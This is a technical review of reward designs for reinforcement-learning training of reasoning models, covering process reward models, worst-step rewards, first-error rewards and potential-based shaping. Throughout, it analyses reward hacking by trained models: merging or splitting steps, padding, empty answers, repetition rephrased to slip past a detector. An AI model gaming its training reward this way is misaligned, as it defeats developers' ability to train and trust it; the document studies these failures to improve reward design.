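Some training runs produced single-step solutions, the opposite of step inflation. One of the rewards in *ScalePRM* gives each step +1/K if the scorer marks it correct and −1/K if not, where K is the number of steps in the solution. The method standardises these rewards over all steps in the group and credits each token with the sum of the standardised rewards from its step to the end. This step credit makes up 20% of the advantage, and the verdict makes up the rest. Without a penalty on steps, the model learned to put its whole solution inside one step marker.

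The paper's explanation is that one step earns 1/1, while several steps dilute the reward. But a fully correct solution earns K × 1/K = 1 in total, whatever K is. The incentive to merge comes from the standardisation. If μ is the mean step reward in the group and σ the standard deviation, the credit of the first step in a fully correct solution is

(1 − Kμ)/σ,

so every additional step costs μ/σ. Suppose a group has two fully correct solutions, one with a single step and one with four. Their step rewards are 1 and four times 0.25, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The one-step solution gets a credit of 2, and the first step of the four-step solution gets −2.

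Cheng and colleagues had run into the same problem while developing PURE, their method for training on the worst step. In one version, they subtracted from each step's reward the average step reward of the other answers in the group. If two answers had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more. Their scorer treated a blank line as the start of a new step, and the model stopped writing blank lines.

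Subtracting a constant from every step's reward changes the total by an amount that depends on how many steps the model writes, so the constant is not a baseline in the policy-gradient sense. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a single number from each token's reward-to-go. They computed that number from the other answers in the group, dividing by the maximum answer length instead of each answer's own length.

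### Training on the worst step

PURE trains on the lowest step score, which Math-Shepherd used only to rank finished solutions. For a solution with step scores r₁ to rₙ, it maximises the expected value of

min(r₁, …, rₙ).

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get 0. With exact minimums, all six steps of the wrong answer W get 0.6. The first steps of S and P get 0.8, and their other steps get 0.

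To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores and leave the summation in place. Each score becomes

rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

where the temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. As T approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum becomes the exact minimum.

At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the sum is only an approximate minimum. For the sample scores it is 0.827 for S, 0.852 for P and 0.665 for W, so padding again raises the reward. Their scorer gave some wrong steps negative scores, and in their nine-step example the scores range from −0.70 to 0.99, wide enough that an error receives most of the weight. But the steps of a sound solution usually have similar scores, and the transform then behaves more like an average.

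They tested three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. Two AIME problems account for about half of the gap between 0.1 and 0.01, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a closer approximation helps.

For the main experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, a set of human step labels, and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks. In the mixed setting, a random tenth of the problems also had an outcome reward.

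| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Worst-step reward only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Runs with the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as the outcome-only run in about 30% as many training steps. The final accuracies are harder to interpret because each comes from the best checkpoint of its run. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixed setting beat the outcome reward by 5.0 points, of which 4.5 came from nine more correct answers on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

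The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits the minimum step score with suppressing the reward hacking seen with summed scores, such as planning without solving, because a few high-scoring steps can no longer make up for a wrong one. But Cheng and colleagues found that the minimum only delays reward hacking when the PRM is the sole reward. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM score rose and true accuracy fell sharply at training step 270. All their PRM-only runs eventually failed, most commonly by producing empty or irrelevant answers.

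The scorer can't detect that a solution ends after a harmless line, and using the minimum step score makes the problem worse because each further step may lower it. Without an outcome reward, the best policy is therefore to write one such line and stop. Cheng and colleagues suggest scorers that write out their judgement as a possible remedy. The scorer in *ScalePRM* does this and judged complete solutions, but it still misjudged those with appended problems.

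The result also depends on the scorer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that training with PURE's code and another PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, collapsed in under 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A PRM with the same architecture, trained on the same solutions without the labels, completed the runs on both mathematics models with no sign of reward hacking. On Qwen2.5-7B, both scorers eventually failed. The paper does not fully explain the difference.

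Mixing in some outcome rewards did not remove every failure either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's rewards in a mixed run, long, repetitive answers with correct results began to appear at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Repeating a sound line does not change the minimum step reward, so using the exact minimum does not discourage repetition. When they withheld the outcome reward from answers that a repetition detector caught, the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms.

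### The minimum as a potential

The minimum is also a potential-based reward. Let the potential of a prefix be the lowest step score so far, and let the prompt have potential 1, the highest possible score. Each step then earns the change in this running minimum, and that change is never positive.

| Answer | Running minimum | Bonus at each step | Sum | R + sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (short, correct) | 0.8, 0.8 | −0.2, 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
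| P (padded, correct) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.2, 0, 0, 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| W (long, wrong) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | −0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The bonuses sum to the minimum minus 1, and subtracting 1 from every answer's total doesn't change how answers compare. Padding can't raise the minimum because its potential can't rise. The minimum fails the terminal-potential test because a finished answer's potential doesn't drop to 0. If it did, every answer's bonuses would total −1, and the worst step would no longer affect which answer is best.

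S and P tie here only because their worst steps have the same score. A right answer with a worst step of 0.9 would be the only optimum. The negative scores in PURE also make it possible for a wrong answer to win. In the mixed setting, for example, a right answer whose worst step scores −0.5 totals 0.5, while a wrong answer with no step below 0.6 totals at least 0.6.

PURE's credits also differ from the bonuses in the table and sometimes favour a worse step. Suppose the model has written the first five steps of W, of which the first has the lowest score, 0.8, and is choosing its last step. If the last step scores 0.9, the first step remains the worst, and the last step's credit is 0. If it scores 0.6, it becomes the worst step, and its credit is 0.6. The update therefore favours the weaker last step from this prefix, even though that step lowers the minimum. The drop reduces only the credit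 of earlier steps, which the model can no longer change. Delta, the reward built from differences between neighbouring scores, has a similar timing problem.

Using the change in the running minimum avoids this reversal, since the two endings then earn 0 and −0.2. It can't happen if the weaker step has a negative score, so with Cheng and colleagues' scorer it mostly affects choices between good steps and mediocre ones.

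### Rewarding only the steps before the first error

Liu and colleagues argue that raw PRM scores make poor rewards because they have no clear meaning. They use the PRM only to find the first wrong step, because benchmarks test that ability. Their method, VPPO, gives the last token of a right answer a reward of 1, as GRPO does. For a wrong answer, VPPO finds the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8. The steps before it form the "good prefix", whose last token earns α = 0.5. All other tokens earn 0.

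Among the sample answers, S and P get 1 each and W gets 0.5 for its first five steps. As long as α is below 1, a right answer scores higher than every wrong one, regardless of answer length or PRM errors. VPPO never applies the PRM to right answers, so they all tie. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the outcome reward, provided a right answer fits within the length limit. At α = 1, which the general formula also permits, W would tie with the right answers.

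With a right-or-wrong outcome reward, this leaves the optimal policy exactly unchanged, but it can change the ranking of other policies. A model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise errs in its first step earns 0.4 on average. A model that is never right, but always writes a few sound steps before an obvious mistake, earns 0.5. A wrong answer in which the PRM finds no error earns nothing. Liu and colleagues chose this rule to avoid rewarding undetected errors, but it also gives a model that can't solve a problem a higher reward for a visible mistake than for a hidden one.

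The optimum also moves if the objective includes a KL penalty. With the same reference policy and β = 0.5 as before, the reward of 0.5 for W raises W's share from 5.5% to 13.6%. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues tested the PRM's 0.8 threshold on 1,700 solutions with wrong final answers, in which people had labelled the first error. The PRM found the labelled step in 63.2% of them, stopped too early in 25.0%, stopped too late in 7.3% and found no error in 4.5%. Stopping too late is the harmful case, because wrong steps then earn credit. In a sample from the team's own training runs, with OpenAI's o1 as the judge, the PRM stopped too late 9.3% of the time.

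VPPO is meant to help with problems that the model almost never solves. Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified tree with two options at each of H steps and one correct path. They prove that learning from outcomes alone takes on the order of 2ᴴ/H samples, while rewarding the correct prefix takes on the order of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 steps, a random policy finds the full path about once in a million attempts. The proof assumes a scorer that always recognises the correct path, which is much more than a real PRM can do.

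They also tested whether wrong answers contain useful beginnings. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a partly trained model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded when it continued from the good prefix of one of them. This comparison favours the prefixes because the model continued 32 times from each wrong answer's prefix, giving it up to 1,024 attempts per problem instead of 32.

Splitting returned when VPPO rewarded the whole good prefix, and the model learned to write many more, shorter steps. The total reward gives no reason to split, because a wrong answer earns 0.5 whether its good prefix has one step or ten. But each token's credit depends on where the step containing the first error begins. If a long step contains sound work followed by an error, all its tokens get 0. If the model ends the step just before the error, the tokens in the sound part get 0.5.

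Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of the good prefix, a stretch as long as the prompt. This kept the number of steps stable and improved accuracy. They acknowledge that this length is only an empirical choice and that the method still depends on the model labelling its own steps.

With this change, VPPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, 1.4 on Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.9 on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, averaged over the eight benchmarks. About two thirds of the gain on the 8B model came from one of them, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

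*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses the first error, but gives the whole answer one reward. A right answer gets 1, and a wrong one gets an amount that rises with the share of its steps before the error. With the settings that Liu and colleagues obtained from the developers, this amount is

1 / (1 + exp(20 − 10 × share)),

which is at most 0.00005. A right answer therefore always wins by almost a full point, and the step information is negligible in any group that contains both right and wrong answers. In a group where every answer is wrong, GRPO's normalisation can magnify these tiny differences, and a model can raise the share by splitting its early steps. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this reward did worse than plain GRPO on both base models and 0.2 points better on the instruction-tuned one.

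## Potential-based rewards for reasoning and tool use, 2025–2026

Some recent systems reward each step with the change in a potential and cite the 1999 theorem, either as proof that the optimal policy stays the same or only as inspiration. Whether such rewards preserve the optimal policy depends on three conditions. All finished answers to a prompt must have the same potential. The step rewards must use the same discount factor as the training objective. Each step's credit must include all later step rewards.

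The first condition has a useful exception. Suppose the potential of a finished answer is c times its outcome reward, and the bonuses have weight w. With γ = 1 the total is

R + w[cR − Φ(prompt)] = (1 + wc)R − wΦ(prompt),

which is the outcome reward, rescaled and shifted by a constant. Several of the systems below estimate the potential by asking the model for its answer, so a finished answer's potential is roughly whether it is right.

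Adding a bonus that meets all three conditions to the answer's reward has no effect in plain GRPO, because the bonus cancels out within each group. Any gains from adding a bonus this way must therefore come from violating at least one of the conditions.

### A proof of invariance that leaves a bonus behind

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit proof. Its Thinking Reward Model scores the quality of a whole chain of reasoning. The team trained it only on pairs of solutions with verified correct answers, which a language model had compared for soundness and efficiency. It picked the preferred solution in 88.6% of about 1,500 held-out pairs. Those pairs were labelled the same way, so this figure measures agreement with the labelling model, not with human judgement.

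During training, the reward for an answer is

r = R × (1 − α + αq),

where q is the quality score, squeezed into the range 0 to 1, and α = 0.2. A wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that optimising r preserves the set of optimal policies under R.

Their proof splits the reward into (1 − α)R + αRq and presents the second part as a sum of shaping bonuses. The potential of a prefix is its quality score if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong, and the bare prompt scores 0. Over an answer of T tokens, the bonuses then add up to

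γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = γᵀΦ(s_T),

which for a right answer is the discounted score of the complete response. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a convenience, since nobody has to score the intermediate prefixes. But Φ(s_T) is the very term that Grześ's terminal condition sets to zero.

The table applies the formula to the three sample answers, with invented quality scores and γ = 1.

| Answer | Quality score q | R | Reward r | Reward if finished answers had potential 0 |
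|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (short, correct) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| P (padded, correct) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| W (long, wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S and P tie under R, but only S is optimal under r, so exact invariance fails. In the last column, which meets the theorem's requirements, S and P tie again, but the quality scores no longer affect the reward. The scorer can therefore influence training only through the term that violates those requirements.

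The proof assigns the wrong value to the finished answer. Zhang and colleagues follow the standard argument with Q-values, in which a step's shaped value is its original value minus αΦ(s), and they apply the same rule to the finished answer, giving it a shaped value of −αΦ(s_T). Its value must be 0 because no reward follows it. Suppose S and P had branched only at their last step, from a shared prefix with quality score 0.5. The proof gives both last steps a shaped value of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Their actual shaped rewards are 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.88 and 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.82, so shaping does change their ranking.

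The potential also depends on more than the prefix, because whether the answer is right depends on text the model hasn't written yet. A prefix that can lead to both right and wrong answers would therefore need two potentials. The Q-value argument avoids this by dropping the condition on the outcome, but it then applies to a different reward, one that also gives wrong answers credit for quality.

The reward does satisfy weak preservation. Every right answer earns more than 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so a policy optimal under r never writes a wrong answer to a prompt it can solve. Among right answers, the model learns to write those the scorer rates highest. Zhang and colleagues presumably wanted this result, which can be proved in three lines without a potential.

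This guarantee is weaker for a model that can't solve every problem. A right answer earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on its quality score. A model that is right 90% of the time with quality scores near 1 therefore earns almost 0.9 on average, while a model that is always right with scores near 0 earns barely more than 0.8. The model with the highest reward must still have at least 80% of the accuracy of the most accurate model available.

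Under GRPO, the scorer has the most influence on prompts that the model has already learned to solve. In a group of S, P and W, the advantages are 0.77, 0.64 and −1.41, compared with 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 under R. In a group with only S and P, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the whole update comes from the quality scores. If every answer is wrong, all rewards are 0 and the scorer has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement from one training update. One term measures how much the scorer's advantage varies between actions, and another measures how well that advantage agrees with the advantage under the current policy. Exact shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so if the bonus were invariant as their first theorem claims, both terms would be zero.

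They trained three models with GRPO on R alone, on r with their scorer, and on r with the existing PRM ReasonFlux as the scorer. The table gives average accuracy on five science and general-reasoning benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | R alone | r with ReasonFlux | r with the Thinking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3%, 32.5% | 17.5%, 33.3% | 19.4%, 35.7% |
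| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9%, 44.0% | 30.1%, 44.5% | 31.1%, 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9%, 20.4% | 29.8%, 23.2% | 31.8%, 24.2% |

The gains over R alone range from 2.0 to 3.9 points. ReasonFlux also beat R alone in all six comparisons, so part of the benefit seems to come from ranking right answers at all, not from this particular scorer. If the invariance theorem held for this reward, there would be no reason to expect any of these gains from GRPO.

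### Potentials from forced early answers

The Thinking Reward Model scores only complete answers. Other systems interrupt a model partway through its solution, make it answer immediately, and use the result as the potential of the prefix. This gives a signal for each segment without training a scorer, but it requires many short extra generations.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, cut each solution into 8 or 16 segments at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, the model produces several forced answers of at most 16 tokens, and the share of right ones is the potential. The credit for segment k is

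A_k = R + α[γ_kΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)],

with α = 0.3. The discount γ_k falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer, so the model keeps less of its progress if it took more tokens. Ai and colleagues then give more of each segment's credit to its most uncertain tokens.

They write that a variable discount "theoretically alters the original policy", and argue that preserving the optimal policy would be a mistake because the original objective does not penalize long answers. They instead prove "task consistency", which means that every right answer has a higher total reward than every wrong one if α is below 0.5.

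Their proof counts the outcome reward once per segment, so a correct answer with 16 segments gets 16 points before bonuses. If the outcome reward counts only once, α < 0.5 isn't always enough. The potential of the prompt is the same for every answer, but each of the other boundaries before the end can lower a long-winded answer's bonus by up to 0.1, and the final potential can differ by 1. With 16 segments, the bonuses can therefore differ by 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5 before weighting, so α must be below 1/2.5 = 0.4 to be safe. The value they used, 0.3, is still below this limit.

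But training uses the credit for each step, not the totals. The potential Φ(s_k) acts as a baseline, at least before the reweighting by token. Without it, the credit is R + 0.3 × γ_kΦ(s_{k+1}), which adds to the outcome a reward for being able to answer soon. The two parts would agree, apart from the length discount, if Φ were the model's true chance of success when it continues normally, but Φ comes from forcing the model to answer, which measures something different.

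Suppose the model can write one of two next segments. The first sets up a reliable but long method, after which the model succeeds 90% of the time if it continues but only 10% of the time if forced to answer at once. The second jumps towards a likely guess, and the corresponding success rates are 80% and 60%. Ignoring the discount, the average credits are 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.93 and 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.98, so training favours the segment that leads to success less often. This bias can outweigh a difference of up to 30 percentage points in the current model's chance of success.

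This bias towards early answers may explain much of SHAPE's reduction in tokens. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers to the 2024 AIME problems averaged 8,772 tokens with GRPO and 6,164 with SHAPE. When Ai and colleagues fixed the discount at 0.9 instead of varying it with length, the average was 6,955, so about 70% of the reduction remained. On the 2025 problems, 56% remained.

On five mathematics benchmarks, SHAPE raised the average accuracy of three models by 2.6, 3.8 and 3.1 points over GRPO and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. It also outperformed GRPO on science and programming questions that were not in the training data, which suggests that pressure to answer early did little harm at this weight.

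With a steeper discount, whose floor was 0.7 instead of 0.9, the model cut its reasoning short and performance collapsed. Ai and colleagues call this mathematically inevitable, because a segment that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1 then earns a negative bonus. But a negative bonus alone doesn't explain the collapse, because the same Φ(s_k) is subtracted whichever segment comes next. The floor also limits the difference in credit between a long and a short segment to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so some other part of the training must have amplified that difference.

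SHAPE builds on an earlier method, MRT, which Ai and colleagues describe as giving segment k the credit

R + α[R − Φ(s_k)] = (1 + α)R − αΦ(s_k).

This is the rescaled outcome reward minus a baseline, so it satisfies all three conditions, allowing for the exception about terminal potentials. Ai and colleagues object that a model could deliberately enter low-potential states to earn larger bonuses for recovering. That would be a danger if each segment's credit included later bonuses, but with this formula the segment that lowers the potential gains nothing from doing so. They found that MRT's potentials fell more often late in training, but they offer no direct evidence that the model lowered them deliberately.

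In the paper's tests, MRT was 0.2 points less accurate than GRPO on two models and 1.5 points more accurate on the third, roughly what one would expect of a baseline. Its answers were also 14% to 24% shorter, which a baseline does not explain.

### Confidence as part of the potential

A forced answer can also reveal how sure the model is. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, insert a prompt for the final answer after every step. They measure correctness as the probability that the model gives to the tokens of the true answer, and confidence from how concentrated its predictions are. The potential combines them:

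Φ = 1.5 × correctness × confidence + 0.5 × correctness − confidence.

The potential is 1 when the model is confident in a right answer, −1 when it is confident in a wrong one, and 0 when it has no idea of the answer. A step that commits the model to a mistake therefore lowers the potential, whereas a plain success rate would be 0 before and after the step.

Wu and colleagues describe this potential as inspired by the 1999 theorem, but they depart from the theorem in several ways. They rescale each change in potential by the range of changes in the batch, take its exponential, and subtract the batch average, so changes that cancel under ordinary shaping no longer cancel. For example, if the changes in a batch range from −1 to 1, a step that loses 0.6 and a step that regains it have exponentials of 1.22 and 2.23, which total 3.45. Two steps that change nothing have exponentials of 1.65 each,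 which total 3.30, so losing and regaining potential gives a higher total than leaving it unchanged.

Training doesn't reward that detour directly, because each step receives only its own term and the step that lowers the potential is penalised. The term favours the next step that leads to the highest potential, as in SHAPE. The final potential isn't reset to zero either, and it depends on confidence as well as correctness, so a hesitant wrong answer ends with a higher potential than a confident wrong one.

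A second part of the method discourages checking an answer that is already right. Once the potential has exceeded 0.9, later steps receive a smaller share of the outcome advantage, whether that advantage is positive or negative. If the model finds the right answer and then abandons it, the later steps therefore receive less of the penalty for the wrong result. Only the change-in-potential term still penalises the step that abandoned the right answer.

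Wu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME than the untrained model, with answers 25.1% shorter. Compared with DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO without step rewards, average accuracy over six benchmarks was only 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8 points higher on three models, while answers were 17%, 18% and 6% shorter, so the evidence is better for shorter answers than for more accurate ones.

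### Rewards for tool calls

Tool calls make natural boundaries for a potential, since the model knows something different before and after each one. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They ask for its answer just before the tool call and again after it has reasoned about the result. Each answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The reward for the call is

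Δ = score after − score before,

so a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2 and a call that changes nothing earns 0.

A model cannot increase Δ by writing its conclusion into its early reasoning, because that raises both scores and leaves their difference the same. Feng and colleagues compared this method with a variant that added the two scores. The variant's accuracy reward rose fastest at first but ended below plain GRPO's. On five benchmarks, the full method averaged 72.0% and the variant 67.5%. They claim that the difference is "more resistant" to this kind of hacking, which is narrower than claiming that it preserves the optimal policy.

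The difference, Δ, has the potential form, but it covers only part of the response. Full shaping would also reward the reasoning before the call with the change in score from the model's first guess to its answer just before the call. The total would then be the final score minus a constant, which only shifts the outcome reward. Without the reward for that earlier reasoning, the total is Δ, and the model can raise it by answering wrongly before the call.

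Suppose four responses to one question all end with the right answer. Two already had it before the tool call, so Δ = 0, and two had a wrong one, so Δ = 2. After GRPO's normalisation, the tool credits are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and Feng and colleagues apply them to the whole response with a weight of 0.15. If all four are also formatted alike, the outcome advantage is zero, so the update lowers the probability of reasoning that solved the problem without the tool and raises that of reasoning that needed it. Feng and colleagues removed training questions that their starting model always answered correctly, which makes such groups rarer early in training, but more appear as the model improves.

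The method differs from shaping in two other ways. First, if a tool call misleads the model, the method sets the call's negative tool credit to zero, so only the outcome advantage penalizes the call. Second, it applies the outcome advantage only to the parts of the answer that Δ identifies as responsible. For example, if the answer was wrong both before and after the call, the call and the reasoning after it are not penalized, because Feng and colleagues want the model to keep trying tools on hard questions. Turning off this routing lowered the five-benchmark average from 72.0% to 70.0%.

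Across twelve benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1%, compared with 63.7% for the best competing agent of similar size. The competing agents used different training data, and both ablated variants kept some form of tool reward, so these figures don't show how much the tool reward adds to plain GRPO. The model answered faster than the competing agents, taking 2.3 seconds on one benchmark compared with 3.6 for the closest competitor, partly because it made fewer calls.

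*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to reward agents that search for information. The potential is the likelihood that this teacher model assigns to the correct answer, and each turn of reasoning and a tool call earns the increase in that likelihood. If the teacher stays fixed, so does the potential function, whereas the success rates in SHAPE change during training.

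Xie and colleagues describe the guidance as policy-invariant. That requires finished answers to have potential 0, so that the final turn's reward subtracts the potential reached by then. Without this subtraction, a model could earn reward for raising the teacher's likelihood of the right answer even if its own answer is wrong. Suppose the potential is the logarithm of that likelihood, which starts at 20%. A model that answers correctly from memory, without searching, would earn a total of 1. A model that finds a document that raises the likelihood to 90%, then misreads it and answers wrongly, would earn ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.5.

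On seven question-answering benchmarks, TIPS improved a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score by 11.8% relative to PPO, and training was more stable. A bonus that satisfied the conditions would reduce noise in PPO's updates, so it should make training more stable.

The search reward in *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is not a potential difference. It compares the model's confidence in the correct answer after a search with its confidence if the search had returned random documents. Successive rewards are measured against different random documents, so they don't cancel. Liang and colleagues therefore had to block several exploits by hand. They divided each bonus by the length of the query, because longer queries would otherwise earn more. They also reduced negative rewards to a tenth, because full penalties for bad searches taught the model to stop searching. With a properly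 terminated potential, searching badly and not searching would receive the same total bonus, so the totals would not discourage searching. With a 3-billion-parameter model, IG-Search averaged 43.0% exact matches, 1.6 points above the best method that rewards only whole answers.

### Subgoals that change the potential

A potential that depends on the agent's current subgoal needs extra care. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose a game-playing agent whose language model writes a list of subgoals and scores progress towards the current one, with the score used as the potential. They claim that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies, but they do not claim that the agent performs better.

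Their proof assumes a discount factor below 1 and an endless run, so that the last potential vanishes, but their numerical check uses a task that ends. With every potential set to 1 and γ = 0.9, the shaped value of the best policy is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. The 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state, which the proof assumes to be zero. The best policy stays the same here because the task has only one ending.

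The larger problem is that the bonus scores both states against the same subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, it receives credit for a score near 1, but the next step deducts only the new subgoal's score, which may be near 0. The agent keeps the difference, as it would if the scorer changed between steps, so it would gain reward by completing subgoals that the task doesn't need. When Hounwanou and colleagues tested their planner on 20 tasks, its plans averaged 8 subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the hand-written solutions. Scoring the next state against the new subgoal, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation.

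### Tactics in formal proofs

Formal theorem proving has a more reliable source of step feedback than any learned scorer. In Lean, a proof assistant, a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and the software checks each one. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these checks into rewards. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score a constant d₁, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score another constant d₂. Kim and Yun subtract the group's pass rate from each score and add the result to GRPO's outcome advantage at the tactic's first token.

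They call this "a discrete approximation" of potential-based shaping, in which the potential is the probability that the partial proof can be completed and an error state has potential 0. The approximation can be wrong because Lean checks whether a tactic is valid, not whether it helps. For example, the tactic `exfalso` replaces the current goal with a contradiction to be proved. Lean accepts it even when the assumptions don't contradict each other, which makes the proof impossible to finish. The potential should then drop to 0, but the tactic still scores d₁, like any other valid tactic in a failed proof.

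Kim and Yun also say they don't compute returns. They argue that a bad tactic shouldn't earn credit from later rewards, and report that return-based credit made training unstable. The update can therefore favour safe tactics over useful ones. Suppose d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 0. A safe tactic never causes an error, but the proof succeeds only 10% of the time after it. A bold tactic succeeds 15% of the time and otherwise fails at once. Their average tactic scores are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and 0.15. With a group pass rate of about 12%, the outcome advantage is about 0.15 higher for the bold tactic, so the safe tactic's total is still about 0.25 higher.

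The reward may also encourage padding in successful proofs. Ending a proof earns the outcome advantage, while starting another valid tactic earns the same amount plus 1 minus the pass rate. A command such as `skip`, which does nothing, would earn the extra credit. Kim and Yun don't report models doing this.

Kim and Yun used tactic rewards to train two provers with 7 billion parameters each, and allowed 64 attempts per theorem. After this training, the provers' success rates on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, rose from 56.7% to 59.2% and from 57.2% to 57.8%. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, one prover's rate fell from 19.1% to 19.0% and the other's rose from 17.7% to 18.5%. Kim and Yun report that tactic rewards also beat outcome-only training in most settings.

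### The conditions side by side

A terminal potential proportional to the outcome reward counts as acceptable in the table because it only rescales that reward. The entries in the TIPS row are what must hold for its claim of invariance to be true, so the row is not an independent verdict on that claim.

| System | Terminal potentials | Discount | Credit for later bonuses | Effect on the optimum |
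|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Reward Model | Unequal: right answers keep their quality scores | Matches if γ = 1 | Full, through one reward for the whole answer | Weak preservation for solvable prompts |
| SHAPE | Close to the outcome reward | Varies with segment length | None | Can favour early answers over accurate ones |
| MRT, as the SHAPE paper describes it | Equal to the outcome reward | Matches | Full | Unchanged: a rescaled reward and a baseline |
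| Step-potential method | Unequal: depend on confidence | None, but the exponential prevents cancellation | None | No guarantee |
| TACO | Close to the outcome reward, but the bonus before the call is missing | Matches | Whole answer, with negative credits removed | Can favour being wrong before the call |
| TIPS | Must be 0 | Must match | Must be full | Unchanged if all three hold |
| Lean tactic rewards | 0 after an error, but successful proofs score every tactic | None | None | No guarantee |
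| Subgoal scores | Assumed to vanish in an endless run | Matches, but the potential changes with the subgoal | Full only without extra discounting in PPO | Can favour needless subgoals |

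## Converting an arbitrary step reward so that it keeps the optimum, 2015–2026

The systems in the previous section each needed a potential designed for the task. Other researchers have tried to use a fixed recipe to convert any existing step reward, such as summed PRM scores, into one that cannot change the optimal policy. Below, F is the original step reward and F′ is the converted one.

### Learning a potential from the reward

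In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a conversion for experts who want to reward actions directly, without inventing a potential. While the agent learns its usual Q-values, it also learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), for the reward −F. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −F(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

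which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = F(s, a). The converted reward F′ is this difference, computed from the latest estimates of Φ, so it has the potential-based form and still reproduces the expert's reward.

This potential depends on the action, so the learner has to add it back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial potential Φ₀ matters for this correction, so starting Φ at zero makes it unnecessary. They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, towards the goal. An agent that received the bonus directly got stuck in a loop and performed worse over time, while the agent with the converted bonus learned faster than one with no bonus.

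Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found the error in the argument in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). If an agent takes action a in state s at time t, the bonuses from then on add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the potential at time t. So the initial potential is the right correction only for the first action of a run.

A shorter argument also shows that the claim must fail. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that F′ equals F on average once Φ has settled, so an agent that receives F′ is then, on average, trained on R + F. If a model writes the long wrong answer, W, with γ = 1 and the PRM scores as F, Φ settles at −5.0 for the first step. The converted bonuses then total 5.0, the same as the raw scores, and W is again the best answer.

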